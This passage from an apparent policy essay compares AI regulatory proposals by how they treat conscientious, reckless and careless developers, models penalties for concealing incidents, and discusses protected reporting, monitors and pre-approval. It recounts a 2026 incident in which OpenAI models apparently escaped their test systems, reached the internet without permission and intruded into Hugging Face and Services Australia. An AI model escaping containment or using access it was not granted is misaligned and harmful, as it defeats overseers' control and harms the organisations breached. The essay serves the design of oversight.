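| US federal review | In operation, but voluntary | Knave | It can stay out or withdraw |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Knave | Nobody can stop a release after a bad result |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Careless | The power to block covers deployment, but a model can do harm during testing |
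| Amodei's November plan | Proposal | Saint | The wait costs a careful company as much as a reckless one |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Draft bill | Knave | Private verifiers may compete for its business |
| ARI's government examination | Proposal | Careless | An understaffed examiner may miss what the company missed |

Some of these judgements are close. SB 53 handles careless developers almost as badly as knaves, and someone who thinks the main danger is a bloated bureaucracy would list the saint as the worst-handled type in more rows. Amodei's plan is the only one that handles saints worse than knaves or careless developers, because the others demand little that a saint wouldn't already do. Legislators seem to have worried a lot about burdening conscientious companies, and have mostly avoided it by leaving knaves and careless developers too much freedom.

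A malicious developer would ignore most of these rules. The EU can order a model's withdrawal, and Anthropic and Amodei propose blocking powers. These are the right kind of powers, but a government would need control over the developer's computers to enforce them.

### Rewarding reports and punishing concealment

No row in the table would work well for all three kinds of developer, so an overseer might do better to combine parts of several. It could start with duties that add little work for a saint because it performs them already, such as running monitors on every system where it tests dangerous abilities, keeping logs that staff can't alter and carrying out a minimum set of tests. The minimum matters because, as Arnold and Llerena explain, a company can avoid a reporting duty by assessing less if it has to submit only the risk assessments it happens to make and nobody specifies what they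 must contain.

The combined regime could then treat a reported incident gently and a concealed one severely, somewhat as the FAA does with pilots. How severe the penalty for concealment needs to be depends on what else a report will cost the company. Suppose that if an incident becomes known, the developer loses *L* in contracts and lawsuits and also pays a fine *P* for the failure behind it. If the developer hides the incident, there is a chance *d* that the overseer finds out. It then loses *L* and *P* anyway, and pays a further penalty *C* for concealment. A knave reports only if:

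*C* ≥ (*L* + *P*) × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

| Lost contracts and lawsuits (*L*) | Fine for the failure (*P*) | Chance of discovery (*d*) | Penalty for concealment needed (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | None | 20% | $120 million |
| $30 million | $50 million | 20% | $320 million |
| $30 million | None | 50% | $30 million |
| $30 million | $50 million | 50% | $80 million |

If the chance of discovery is 20%, every extra dollar of punishment for what a report reveals requires four more dollars of punishment for hiding it. Reliable logs and whistleblower protections raise the chance of discovery, which lowers the necessary penalty to one a court might impose. SB 53 caps the penalty for failing to report an incident at $1 million, so a knave facing the losses in the first row would report only if it were about 97% sure of getting caught.

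The calculation applies only to a developer that knows about the incident. A penalty for concealment cannot influence a careless developer that never noticed the incident, and such a developer should not have to pay it. The law would therefore define concealment as knowing about an incident and failing to report it. It would also need a separate, smaller penalty for failing to keep the monitors and logs that would have revealed the incident. Otherwise, a dishonest developer would switch them off to protect itself.

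A knave might also report incidents just to escape punishment. Conditions like the FAA's would limit this, and the law could also refuse protection when a company reports a second incident from a cause it failed to fix after the first. A careless developer could lose protection this way too, but only after a clear warning.

### When a report is also evidence

Protected reporting conflicts with punishment because it works only if companies trust the protection. An attorney general who suspects recklessness will want the company's report, since it may be the only account of what happened. If she can use it in court, the next company will have its lawyers write the report and include as little as possible.

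SB 53 doesn't really resolve this. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists and rivals can't get them. Companies send the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general brings the lawsuits, so the law could have kept reporting separate from enforcement. But it allows the office to pass reports to other state agencies and doesn't bar their use as evidence.

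One compromise would stop officials from using the report itself against the company but let them prove the same facts from other sources, such as logs, subpoenaed emails and witnesses. This would protect a saint or a careless developer from losing a case because of its candour. Officials would lose some evidence against a reckless developer, and investigators would have to show that they had not used the report to find their other evidence. This would be easier to show if one team read the reports and another prepared the cases.

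The law should also distinguish between punishing a company and stopping a danger. If a protected report shows that a model can escape from its test system, a regulator must be able to halt the test the same day. The expense of a halt will deter some companies from reporting, but a regulator that can't act on such a report is of little use. The penalty for concealment must therefore also outweigh the cost of a halt.

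A single state can't offer complete protection. California could promise not to use a report, but that promise wouldn't bind New York, the Federal Trade Commission or the victims' lawyers. OpenAI already has to consider several of these parties. Duball recounts that the day before California announced its subpoena, news reports suggested the Federal Trade Commission was about to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. A federal law could set one rule for everybody, but Congress would have to be willing to override the states.

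Services Australia needed to know quickly that an OpenAI agent had been inside its systems, but an organisation that receives such a notice may well sue. It would be unfair to hide the incident from the victim to make the company feel safe reporting it. The duty to notify victims should therefore apply whatever protection the regulator gives developers that report incidents, even though reporting will then always carry some risk of a lawsuit.

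### Help for the careless and approval for the irreversible

A careless developer also needs guidance on good practice. An agency could publish minimum standards for test systems, visit each developer regularly and advise on what it finds.

But the advice can get in the way of enforcement. If an inspector approves a company's monitors in March and they fail in May, the company will point to her approval in court. Inspectors who know this may give only vague advice, which doesn't help the company. The agency could have different people advise and enforce, and state that advice does not excuse a later failure. Managers might still hesitate to show their worst problems to an adviser whose colleague could prosecute them.

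Minimum standards can also lead a saint to aim lower, as the case of Stone's factory owners suggests. Companies could promise more in their own frameworks, but SB 53 discourages ambitious promises by fining developers for breaking any promise they make there. A law could instead fine companies for falling below the minimum and require only a prompt public explanation when they miss their own higher standards. A knave could then make and break higher promises more easily, but that is probably worth accepting because the minimum would still bind it.

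Approval in advance is the most burdensome requirement, so it makes sense to reserve it for a short list of irreversible harms, such as the theft or publication of a dangerous model's weights. This would spare a trustworthy developer most of the delays, but it would also reward weak testing, because a developer that finds no dangerous ability does not have to wait. The regulator would therefore need to have evaluators not chosen by the developer run at least the tests that decide whether a model needs approval.

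These parts might have worked together in OpenAI's case in 2026. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models were reaching the internet without permission. If the law had required developers to report any loss of containment within three days, and imposed no fine for what they reported, a regulator would have known by early June. It could have stopped the tests until the monitors worked, several weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. If managers had known and decided not to report, they would have risked a large penalty once it came out through an employee or a log.

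Requiring approval in advance would have made no difference unless the list of what needs approval had included tests of a model's hacking ability with its safeguards removed. Most such tests do no lasting harm, and developers need to run many of them to learn what their models can do. Whether these tests belong on the list depends on how likely an escaped model is to do something irreversible. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, so it is poor evidence either way.
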